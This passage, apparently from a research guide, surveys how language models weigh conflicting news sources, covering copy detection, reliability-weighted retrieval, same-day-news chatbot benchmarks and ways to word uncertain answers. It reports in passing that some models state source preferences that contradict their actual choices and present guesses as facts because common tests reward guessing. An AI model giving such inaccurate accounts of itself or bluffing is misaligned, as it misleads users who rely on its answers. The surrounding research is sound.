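In their model, an independent source is wrong with probability ε, and each question has n equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same true answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false one with probability ε²/n. A copier takes each answer from the other source with probability c. With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the values they used for real data, the likelihood ratios for copying are:

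- 1.2 for each true answer that two sources share
- about 400 for each false answer that they share
- 0.2 for each question on which they differ

A single shared error therefore outweighs a long run of shared correct answers. In a small example from Dong and colleagues, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and added some errors of their own.

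| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
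| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple majority vote gives the wrong employers for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy, and TruthFinder accepts everything in source 3. In the method of Dong and colleagues, detecting copying and finding the true answers depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two. At first it estimates an 87% probability of copying between sources 1 and 2, because they list the same employers for three scientists. That figure drops to 18% once the algorithm has provisionally accepted those three answers as true, while the probabilities of copying among sources 3, 4 and 5 stay high. Discounting the copies corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy. The algorithm gets Carey's employer right when it also gives more weight to sources with a better record.

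Dong and colleagues then used the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookshops, checking 100 of the lists against the books' covers. Majority voting got 71% right. Weighting shops by their accuracy alone got 79%, detecting copies alone got 83%, and doing both got 87%. The most frequently copied shops were not a reliable guide, since a vote among just ten of them got only 58% right.

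In simulations where many sources copied from others, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring the copying did worse than a simple vote. Copiers agree with one another, so they look accurate and gain even more influence.

The method can also resist some deliberate falsification. In a simulated collection with 25 other sources, a thousand sources that copied everything from one falsifier could not overturn a single true answer. But six were enough when they copied only half the time and otherwise answered at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when their lead source was accurate about everything except the planted answer, like a propaganda site that fills its pages with genuine agency news, and the others copied it 80% of the time.

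Copying is harder to detect in breaking news than among bookshops, because the bookshop analysis compared only shops with at least ten books in common, whereas a new rumour is one item. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues point out in *VERA* that very few observers can report anything at the start of a crisis, and that no truth-discovery method works best in all cases. Newsrooms can also share an error without copying each other, for example when ten of them use the same translation program. Dong and colleagues treat a shared false answer as weaker evidence of copying when that answer is unusually common. Even if the newsrooms didn't copy each other, a model counting accounts should treat ten reports that rely on one translation as roughly one account of what the original said.

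Copying is easier to detect in news than in the bookshop data because reporters often name the outlet they are repeating. A model can find many copies by looking for phrases such as "The Telegraph reported".

### Reliability-weighted retrieval

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the loop of rating claims and sources to language models in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Before the system answers users, a language model answers a set of factual questions using documents from one source at a time. The system groups answers with the same meaning and picks a winner for each question by vote, with all sources weighted equally at first. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out questions it had no answer for. The next vote uses those reliabilities as weights, and the process repeats until the weights stop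 changing.

When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant documents, then holds a weighted vote among them. In one test question, about the return date of the television series *Shameless*, two sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three had no answer. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the one that gave 2017 had 0.89, so the 2017 answer won, correctly. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting only four relevant ones cut the text the model processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

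Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimation step on real claims, using Google News for the cross-checks. They estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, against 0.165 according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For an X account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.66 and the true figure was 0.74. The system judged 94.9% of the politician's claims correctly but only 79.5% of the account's, because few other outlets had yet covered such recent events. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a later system that multiplies each document's search ranking score by the reliability of its source.

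The voting formula has no term for copying. If ten outlets repeat each other, their shared answer can win the vote, and they then earn high reliability scores for matching it. The weights are also slow to adjust when a source changes. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a hacker taking over a reliable account, and suggest updating the reliability estimates continuously. News.com.au's ordinarily good record would have caused much the same problem in June 2025, without any hacker.

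### Whether a copy can ever count

Philosophers have argued over whether someone who knows little about a subject should side with the larger group of experts. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives two examples against relying on numbers alone. In one, a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, someone hears a rumour from one person and then from several others. Goldman argues that the others add no credibility if the hearer knows they all accepted the rumour uncritically.

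The odds rule supports Goldman in these extreme cases. A follower who repeats everything the guru says is just as likely to repeat a false statement as a true one, so the repetition has a ratio of 1.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, calls the general idea the non-independence principle and argues that it isn't true in general. Coady says that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption and that the two examples are unconvincing. Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority, but concedes that there is an important truth behind Goldman's principle, and uses what economists call information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people who can see what others have chosen follow them and set aside what they know themselves, so a large majority's view can rest on the private information of the first few.

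The principle fails when copiers are selective. Suppose an editor would reprint a true story from The Telegraph 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, because some of the false ones look wrong to her. She has no evidence of her own about the planes, and her article depends entirely on The Telegraph's, but she is still 1.5 times as likely to reprint the story if it is true. If nine such editors judged the story separately and all reprinted it, their reprints would multiply the odds by 38 and raise the probability of the claim about the cargo planes from 17% to 89%.

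How much a copy counts therefore depends on what the outlet did before repeating the story. There is little sign of selection here. Fox News stated that it had not independently confirmed the nature of the flights. Cargolux's denial was public before The Telegraph published. By 23 June, apparently none of the three outlets Lin examined had issued a correction, though The Telegraph had added the denial to its article. If nine editors all find a story believable because China and Iran are allies, their judgments are not independent, and the factor of 38 does not apply. A model should keep a copy's ratio close to 1 unless there is evidence that the outlet checked something.

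### How models treat named sources

Models do not weigh sources by any such calculation. Schuster and colleagues measured the weights in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each pair described one invented subject, such as a person, place or product, and differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth. The models first chose between the two versions, shown as tables with no source. The researchers then named an invented source for each table and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They ran every comparison in both orders to cancel out the effect of position.

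The models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Since the tables were equally plausible and the sources were fictional, the right answer was that nobody could tell. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, most models gave it a probability below 50%, and several gave it under 3%.

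Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against tables from social media users, and compared three arrangements.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

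The models' shift depended on how many times the text appeared, not on how many users posted it. One user posting the table twice had more effect than one user posting it once, and two users named above a single table had less effect than two users with a table each. A search that returns one article from ten websites creates the same situation.

Telling models to consider the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with training. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters so that its answer after seeing a table twice matched the original model's answer after seeing it once. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source competed with an unnamed one, and kept 72.5% of the model's original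 preference for the government source. The effect of repetition also fell by 78.3% in contests between government and social media, though neither type of source had appeared in the training.

That fix comes from one small model and simple tables, and nobody knows whether it carries over to real articles. It also teaches a model to ignore repeated text but doesn't teach it to find out who had direct knowledge. Two eyewitnesses who give the same account in similar words deserve more weight than one, and a model that has learned only to discount repetition could miss that.

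Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables.

### When the official source is wrong

A model that always ranks governments first will repeat their mistakes and lies. Schuster and colleagues do not claim that their ranking is the right one. They note that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view of them. Official bodies also make plain errors, as the uncorrected EU laws in Gracia's study show.

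State control of the press is a more serious problem, because it makes accounts less independent of each other as well as less reliable. In a Nature study described by NPR, researchers from institutions including the University of Oregon and Purdue University found that language models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. They found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and concluded that the Chinese government's control of the media seems to have given it some influence over what models write in Chinese.

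The study, as NPR describes it, measured how favourable the models' answers were, not how accurate they were. It didn't test whether the models gave official sources too much weight, and English-language reporting has its own slants. But it suggests that a state can influence a model's answers without being cited in them, through the ordinary newspapers the model was trained on. Giving government websites less weight would not remove that influence.

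The odds rule handles official statements better than a fixed ranking does, because it makes the model consider what the official would have said if the claim were false. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. Suppose a government would deny responsibility 98% of the time if it were innocent and 95% of the time if it were guilty. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.03, so its denial should barely change the odds. An admission from the same government would be strong evidence, since governments rarely confess to attacks they did not carry out.

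A statement also deserves more weight if others can check it and the official making it would face consequences for getting it wrong. The New South Wales police had direct knowledge of whom they had charged, and later court cases would have exposed an invented total. A state broadcaster's count of signatures on a petition against a foreign president has neither safeguard. When NPR asked ChatGPT about such a petition in Taiwan, it answered that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. The figure's origin is more useful to a reader than the number of websites carrying it.

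When a ministry directs a country's newspapers, the ministry and the newspapers together provide roughly one account of anything the ministry cares about. Satellite images, court records and foreign correspondents' reports can each add another account if their information did not come from the ministry.

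## Checking memory against retrieved documents

A retrieved court record or correspondent's report helps only if it can change the model's answer. tuenews' *AI often gives incorrect answers* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered that Bashar al-Assad was still president of Syria, long after Ahmed al-Sharaa had become head of the transitional government. When Oula Mahfouz, who works for the German news site, pointed out the error, the chatbot kept to its answer and corrected it only when she explicitly asked it to. Outdated training data is a likelier cause than hallucination, the site's explanation, because Assad had been president.

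### From the date to the decision

A model should first compare the date of the event with its knowledge cutoff. If the question is who holds an office, it should use today's date instead, because the answer can change at any time. Assad lost power in December 2024, so a model whose training data ended that summer has no record of his fall. A cutoff in early 2025 might not help much, because the training data would include two decades of text naming Assad as president and only a few weeks of reports about his successor. The model also needs to know the current date, or it may treat the end of its training data as the present. Suzgun and colleagues included the current date in their questions to chatbots.

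The next step is to search for a first-hand source in its original language. For Syria, that means searching in Arabic for government statements and for reports by journalists in Damascus. An English search mostly finds translations and summaries, which may garble the original.

The model then has to work out what kind of conflict it has found. "Assad is president" and "al-Sharaa leads the transitional government" were both true, at different times, so the retrieved report doesn't show that the older one was wrong at the time. Two figures can also differ because they count different things, as the police and inquiry figures for deliberately lit bushfires did. The model has to choose between its memory and the retrieved document only after ruling out these explanations.

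### When a document should override memory

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, sort questions by whether the model's memory holds the right answer and whether the retrieved documents do.

| Right answer in memory | Right answer in the documents | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer from memory and ignore the documents |
| No | Yes | Answer from the documents |
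| No | No | Reply that it doesn't know |

The researchers train models to prefer these responses. In the last case, they mark even a correct answer as the wrong response, because the model could only have guessed it.

The table is easier to apply during training than once the model is in use. Shin and colleagues count an answer as known if the model gives it often enough in repeated attempts without documents, and they use GPT-4o to judge whether the documents contain it. Both checks require the correct answer, which may not be available for an event that happened this morning. The two middle rows can also look identical to a model, since in both it remembers one thing and reads another.

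When memory and a retrieved document conflict, the best clue to which is right is whether the fact could have changed since the training cutoff. A new document should override memory if it describes a later situation and its author had direct knowledge or relied on someone who did. Reports of al-Sharaa's position clearly meet these conditions, as do the later New South Wales police figures, which cover a longer period.

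A recent publication date alone is not enough. Suppose that a web page from 2026 states that police had arrested 183 arsonists by 6 January 2020. The page is newer than the model's memory of 24 people charged, but it concerns the same period and offers no new evidence about it. Memory should resist unless the page explains where the smaller figure came from and why it was wrong, as a proper correction would. Even then the model should look for the police statement, because it can't cite its own memory to a reader. (In Gracia's tests, models picked the corrected version of a law almost every time when labels identified it, so a document's date and status should go into the prompt with its text.)

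Models can also rely too heavily on memory. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests, 8.2% of the chatbots' errors came from overriding retrieved evidence with their own reasoning or earlier beliefs. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini was one of the more accurate chatbots overall, so overriding retrieved evidence may have helped it on other questions.

### Chatbots and same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on news from 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 five-option questions a day for each service, 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and the wrong options imitated common mistakes, such as crediting a statement to the wrong person. The chatbots gave 12,600 answers with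 web search on.

The table shows their scores, together with results from a smaller set of questions that contained a false premise.

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | False premise noticed | Correct, false-premise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
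| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Four of the six exceeded 90%. Gemini 3 Flash might have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, but the researchers estimate the effect at about one point at most.

The chatbots scored lower when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. On one day in April, they answered 86.9% of 850 items correctly with options and 70–71% without them, depending on which AI model graded the written answers. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. People rarely give a chatbot five options, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use.

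Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the same subject with different details and answered from that. Failed searches therefore accounted for 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3%. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the division between similar categories is rough.

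Some of the rarer errors were facts that the chatbots had garbled themselves. In 4.5% of the wrong answers they attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, and in 1.5% they dropped a qualifier, for example by treating a proposed measure as enacted. The questions were based on BBC reports, so these rates don't show how well a chatbot would handle a page that was already garbled.

A chatbot often can't access the original report. The BBC restricts automated access to its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its articles without permission. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, the gap almost certainly reflects compliance with such restrictions as well as search quality. Claude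 still answered nine in ten questions correctly, evidently using other outlets. Relying on other outlets works for a widely reported fact, but the chatbot then depends on how accurately they repeated it.

### The gap in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages, and the site they cited most for Hindi questions was English Wikipedia.

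In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Searching in Hindi would have been more likely to turn up the article, but it would not have shown which figure was right, because the two sources covered different groups and periods. The researchers scored answers against the BBC article, so a chatbot could lose a point for a defensible figure. They also scored answers about the length of the India–Bangladesh border against the article's figure of 2,500 miles, although standard references give 4,096 kilometres.

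Language explains only part of the gap. BBC Hindi carried more stories about local affairs, transport and education, subjects on which the chatbots did worse in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search engines towards English pages. Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared stories on the same topic. Search also helped less in Hindi, raising GPT-5's accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 31 points on questions from the US and Canada service.

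### Questions that contain the error

A false claim can also reach a model through the user's question. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from the US and Canada service and added a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer. One question concerned an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The article described the nine people who died, but the question was about the makeup of the group of six survivors. One wrong option was the article's exact description of the dead.

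The four chatbots had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same service, but they scored 19–70% on this test. GPT-5 scored lowest, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and accepted the false premise in 64% of cases.

Chatbots that noticed the error did not always answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises and still chose the wrong option more than half the time, while Grok 4 flagged fewer and scored highest. The researchers think Grok's search often found the correct facts even when it missed the false premise. That explanation is uncertain because they define a correct answer inconsistently, in one place as rejecting the premise or recovering the facts and in another as declining to answer. The test was also small, with 100 questions per chatbot, all in English and all altered by one method.

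In the Syrian case, the user was right and the chatbot should have given way, which looks like the reverse of this problem. A chatbot can't tell from the user's wording which situation it is in. In both, it should treat the user's version as a reason to search and leave the disputed detail out of the query. A search for "Lake Tahoe avalanche victims and survivors" can return an article that contradicts the user's version, while a search for "six survivors, three guides" is more likely to return pages that seem to confirm it.

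### When the documents contradict each other

A successful search often returns accounts that disagree. Kurfali (2026) calls it "conflict blindness" when a model receives incompatible evidence and gives one answer without revealing the conflict. This differs from hallucination because part of the evidence supports the answer. A reader who follows the citation will find a page that agrees with the answer and may never learn that another page contradicts it.

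Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, measured how often this happens. They hid three incompatible statements in Wikipedia text of up to 5,000 words and asked models about them. For example, they asked for the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, after different sentences in the text had given it as Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith. They varied how often each name appeared and where. None of the names was correct, so a good response would have pointed out the contradiction.

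Across ten models, 82.6% of responses gave a single name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The paper concludes that models almost always fail to signal uncertainty. That is fair for models such as Gemma-2-9b, which gave a single name 98.2% of the time, but too strong for others such as Qwen2.5-32B, which named several candidates or declined in about 35% of cases. The prompt ended with the word "Answer:", which may have encouraged a single name.

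Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, behaved differently in a trial with 50 documents, consistently noticing the contradiction and usually refusing to commit to one answer. The researchers had a limited budget and didn't test them further. The finding therefore applies mainly to smaller models, but companies use these in products because they cost less to run.

When a model did choose a name, repetition made it more likely to choose that name, much as in the experiments with named sources. The effect of position varied from model to model. Spelling mattered too. On the geography questions, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth, although both names were meaningless. Qwen2.5-32B explained one choice by saying it preferred the latest statement and another, when the text was arranged differently, by saying it preferred the most frequent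 one. A model's explanation of why it trusted one document may therefore not apply to the next question.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic material. Its collection, ContextConflict, has 5,781 items of six kinds. In three kinds, one answer is correct and the model has to find it despite misinformation, faulty reasoning or outdated evidence. In the other three, the documents differ in viewpoint or level of detail, or describe different people or things with the same name, and the model has to write a balanced summary.

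| Model | Outdated evidence | Misinformation | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-5 did best on misinformation, but the researchers had used GPT-5 to write some of the conflicting evidence, which might have made that evidence easier for it to recognise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result shows why relying on citations is risky. On the misinformation items, the supplied documents supported 89.9% of the claims in its answers, the highest share of the seven models tested, but only 38.6% of the answers were correct. Some of the documents were false, so an answer can accurately reflect its sources and still be wrong.

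The summaries drew most heavily on whichever document came first. Yang and colleagues estimated each document's influence by measuring how much it raised the probability of the finished summary. When the documents concerned different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69.0% of the total influence for the small Llama model, even though each item had about three documents. All seven models showed this bias to some degree, and shuffling the documents didn't remove it, because one always comes first.

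The models' internal activity apparently still reflected the conflicts. A simple classifier given only the small Llama model's internal activity could usually distinguish contradictory inputs from consistent ones. Yang and colleagues then shifted that activity towards the average of the activity each document produced on its own. The model's accuracy on outdated evidence rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, a large gain but still a poor score. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

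Making a system look for contradictions before it answers also helps. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports gains of 5.3–6.1 points in correct answers over the best competing methods on three test sets. Some of that gain came from an AI judge giving higher scores to neatly structured answers, and adjusting for this reduced the gains to 3.1–3.7 points. One competing system did worse than ordinary retrieval, probably because it filtered out documents that contradicted the rest. Such filtering is especially risky for garbled news, since the document that disagrees may be the only accurate one.

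### Matching the answer to the conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that a model should first identify the kind of conflict, then base the form of its answer on it. They distinguish five situations.

| What the documents contain | What the answer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without adding doubt | Two reports that police had charged 24 people |
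| Compatible answers to different questions | Combine them and explain the difference | 716 "deliberate" fires and 11 attributed to arsonists |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe each side neutrally | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes |
| Outdated information | Give the latest answer, and mention the older one if useful | Assad and al-Sharaa |
| Misinformation | Disregard the false source | "183 arsonists" |

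In the simplest version of the method, the model reads the question and the search results, names one of these situations, and then writes an answer with that label added to its prompt. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) adds a first step where the model marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one, or irrelevant. Its instructions also state that disagreement alone is not a reason to abstain.

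Cattan and colleagues tested the idea on 458 questions, each with about nine Google results. With an ordinary prompt, 59–68% of answers took the right form. Having the models name the type of conflict first raised the figure by 9 points on average. Giving them the correct type instead raised it by 24 points, to 88–91%. The models can evidently write the right kind of answer but often misjudge which kind they need. The best model identified the type of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time.

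The gain was largest for conflicting opinions, where one Gemini model rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. The same model fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%, when there was no conflict. Prompting a model to look for disagreement can lead it to hedge a plain fact.

We can learn very little about garbled news from these results, because only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation. One was about when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out. One source gave 30 May 2017, the date of the last episode, but the season had started on 4 April. Telling a model to disregard the false source works only if the model can identify it, which it could do here by checking what each date referred to.

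The method fails when most documents share an error. If all nine results repeat one mistranslation, the model will find no conflict and answer directly, as instructed. If eight repeat it and the ninth contains the original statement, the model may label the ninth as misinformation and discard it.

### Debate between copies of a model

Another approach is to give each document to a separate copy of a model and have the copies debate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for searches that return ambiguous, false and irrelevant material together.

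A search on the claim that Chinese cargo planes flew to Iran in June 2025 might return a newspaper report, Cargolux's denial and an explanation of the flight map. Three copies of the model each read a different document and answer from it alone. The first concludes that the planes probably landed in Iran, the second that they didn't, and the third that the line over Iran was an estimate. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasons, and either defends or changes its own answer. After a few rounds, another copy uses the remaining answers to write the final one.

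Reading each document separately keeps the first from influencing how the model interprets the others, and it gives a lone dissenting document full consideration. The exchange between copies can also show why the documents disagree. Once the third copy's output includes the fact that the route on the map was estimated, the first copy can identify that map as the one its newspaper relied on.

A debate can't add information that none of the documents contains. If nine of ten documents are copies of the newspaper report, nine readers will defend it, and the reader with the denial may give in to the apparent consensus. The readers are also copies of the same model, so they share the same gaps and mistaken memories. To limit the damage, a system could group documents that rely on the same source and give each group a single reader. It would also have to stop the final copy from simply counting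 votes. Debate also takes more computation, because every document needs its own reader in every round.

### Turning passages into evidence scores

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, replace discussion with arithmetic. A small model reads each retrieved passage, extracts the answer it supports and gives that answer an evidence score of zero or more. The system merges different wordings of the same answer. If there are M possible answers and a passage's scores add up to E, then

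support for an answer = its score ÷ (E + M)

ignorance = M ÷ (E + M)

An irrelevant passage has scores of zero, so its ignorance is 1 and it supports nothing. The system then combines two passages, a and b, as follows:

conflict K = the sum of (a's support for one answer × b's support for a different answer)

uncertainty U = a's ignorance × b's ignorance + 0.6 × K

The system divides the remaining 1 − U among the possible answers in proportion to their non-conflicting support. An answer's non-conflicting support is the product of the two passages' support for it, plus each passage's support multiplied by the other's ignorance. The system answers directly if U is below 0.35, gives a qualified answer that describes the disagreement if U is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and abstains if U is 0.65 or above.

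Suppose a user asks how many people New South Wales police had charged over alleged deliberately lit fires. The search returns the police statement, which supports 24, and a garbled news article, which supports 183. Both are clearly worded, so assume each scores 8. There are two possible answers, so each passage has support of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 for its own answer and ignorance of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2.

The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The two answers split the remaining 0.58 evenly, at 0.29 each. The system therefore gives a qualified answer and reports both figures. That is better than picking one, but it gives a news site that misread a police statement the same weight as the police force that issued it.

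If the small model had scored the article at only 3, the uncertainty would have been 0.37, with 0.46 for the figure of 24 and 0.17 for 183. The answer would still be qualified, but it would correctly favor 24. However, the formulas have no term for who had direct knowledge, so getting this result depends entirely on the small model's scores.

They have no term for copying either. The table shows what the published formulas give when every passage has a score of 8.

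| Passages, in the order the system combines them | Uncertainty | Support for 24 | Support for 183 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police statement, article | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | Qualified answer |
| Article, copy of the article | 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 | Direct answer: 183 |
| Article, copy, police statement | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.46 | Qualified answer |
| Police statement, article, copy | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 | Direct answer: 183 |

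Two passages with the same error create no conflict, so the system states the false figure with almost no uncertainty. The last two rows contain the same three passages in a different order, and only one order produces a warning. When the police statement comes first, the first article cancels much of the statement's support, leaving little to counter the copy. A search engine that correctly ranks the police statement at the top could therefore lead this system to the wrong answer.

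With two passages, contradiction alone can't make the system abstain. Even if neither passage were assigned any ignorance, the uncertainty would be 0.6, just under the threshold. The system abstains only when the evidence is weak, such as when one passage is irrelevant and the other has a score of 1, which gives an uncertainty of 0.67. This is reasonable for news, since two clear accounts that disagree are worth reporting to the user.

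Hossain and colleagues tested their system, EvidentialRAG, on questions with unreliable or contradictory documents. They report unsupported or false claims in 34.8% of its answers, compared with 45.3% for the best competing system and 68.4% for ordinary retrieval. The share of conflicts described properly rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. The researchers adjusted the 34.8% and 51.2% figures after people had checked a sample of answers, but they don't mention adjusting the competing systems' figures, so the comparison may not be fair. EvidentialRAG also abstained more often, in 39.2% of cases compared with 25.1%. On ordinary questions, it did about as well as its best competitor.

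Treating copies as one passage before scoring would fix the last row of the table, because the system would again have one police statement and one article. It would not help if every retrieved passage came from the same mistranslation, but memory can sometimes expose that error. Shin and colleagues score the model's memory separately from the documents and measure the conflict between them with the same branch of mathematics. If the model's memory contained the figure of 24, the system would register a disagreement even if every document gave 183. For an event after the cutoff, the model has no such memory, so the system would need to find the original statement.

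## Wording the answer

A model still has to reply when it cannot find the original statement. Even when it finds the statement, careless wording can waste that work. For example, a reader may stop before reaching a correction in the sixth paragraph.

### Four forms of answer

A model can state a fact outright, attribute it to a source, describe the competing versions, or abstain. The last two examples in the table are invented.

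| Form | Example | Evidence that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | "The Cargolux planes did not land in Iran." | Checkable first-hand evidence, with nothing credible against it |
| Attributed statement | "New South Wales police said on 6 January 2020 that they had charged 24 people." | One source with direct knowledge, or a figure that depends on who counted and when |
| Competing versions | "The army says it hit a fuel depot. Two residents told reporters that it hit a school." | Credible accounts that still conflict after the model has checked dates and definitions |
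| Abstention | "I found no reliable count of the injured." | No account from anyone with direct knowledge |

An attribution can be accurate and still mislead. "The Telegraph reported that Chinese cargo planes flew to Iran" is true, but the newspaper had no direct knowledge of the flights. The model should name the person or organisation that did, and it has to check that this source made the statement. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

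Competing versions do not automatically deserve equal space. Ten articles that rely on one press release count as one version, and a version without evidence needs only a short explanation of where it came from.

One answer can combine several of these forms, because a model is often surer of one part of a claim than another. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that a model should give the most useful response that meets a required level of confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure that police charged people over fires allegedly lit on purpose, but only 60% sure that they charged 24 people. If the required level is 75%, it can state the first part and leave out the number. If the part it states is false, the result is a gist error.

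### A poor answer and a good one

A user asks whether police arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales during the 2019–20 fires. A poor answer might read:

> According to reports, around 183 arsonists were arrested in New South Wales during the 2019–20 bushfires, although some sources dispute this. The situation was complex and the true number may never be known. Please consult official sources for the latest information.

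A good answer might read:

> No. New South Wales police said on 6 January 2020 that they had taken legal action, which could mean just a caution, against 183 people over bushfire-related offences since 8 November 2019. They had charged 24 of them over allegedly deliberate fires, and the charges were unproven. Most of the others faced action for things like ignoring a fire ban or dropping a lit cigarette. In a later police count, which started from 1 August 2019, 55 people faced action over allegedly deliberate fires.

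Someone who reads only the first line of the poor answer will come away with the false claim. The good answer rejects it in one word, then explains what the figure of 183 covers. It also uses the police's own terms, "legal action" and "charged", in place of "arrested" and "arsonists".

A reader can look for a police statement from 6 January but can't check "according to reports". "Around" makes an exact count look like an estimate. "Some sources dispute this" gives a Facebook post the same weight as the police, and "may never be known" suggests that a number police had published might stay unknown. The poor answer also sends the user to official sources without naming one, so the user has to do the search that the model should have done.

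The poor answer gives no date for its figure. The good answer gives the start date of each count, so the rise from 24 to 55 doesn't look like a trend. It is about twice as long, but a user in a hurry could stop after its third sentence.

### When guessing pays

Models often present guesses as facts, and Kalai and colleagues trace this partly to how developers score them. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while admitting ignorance scores zero. A search engine does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search fails.

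Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p then has

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

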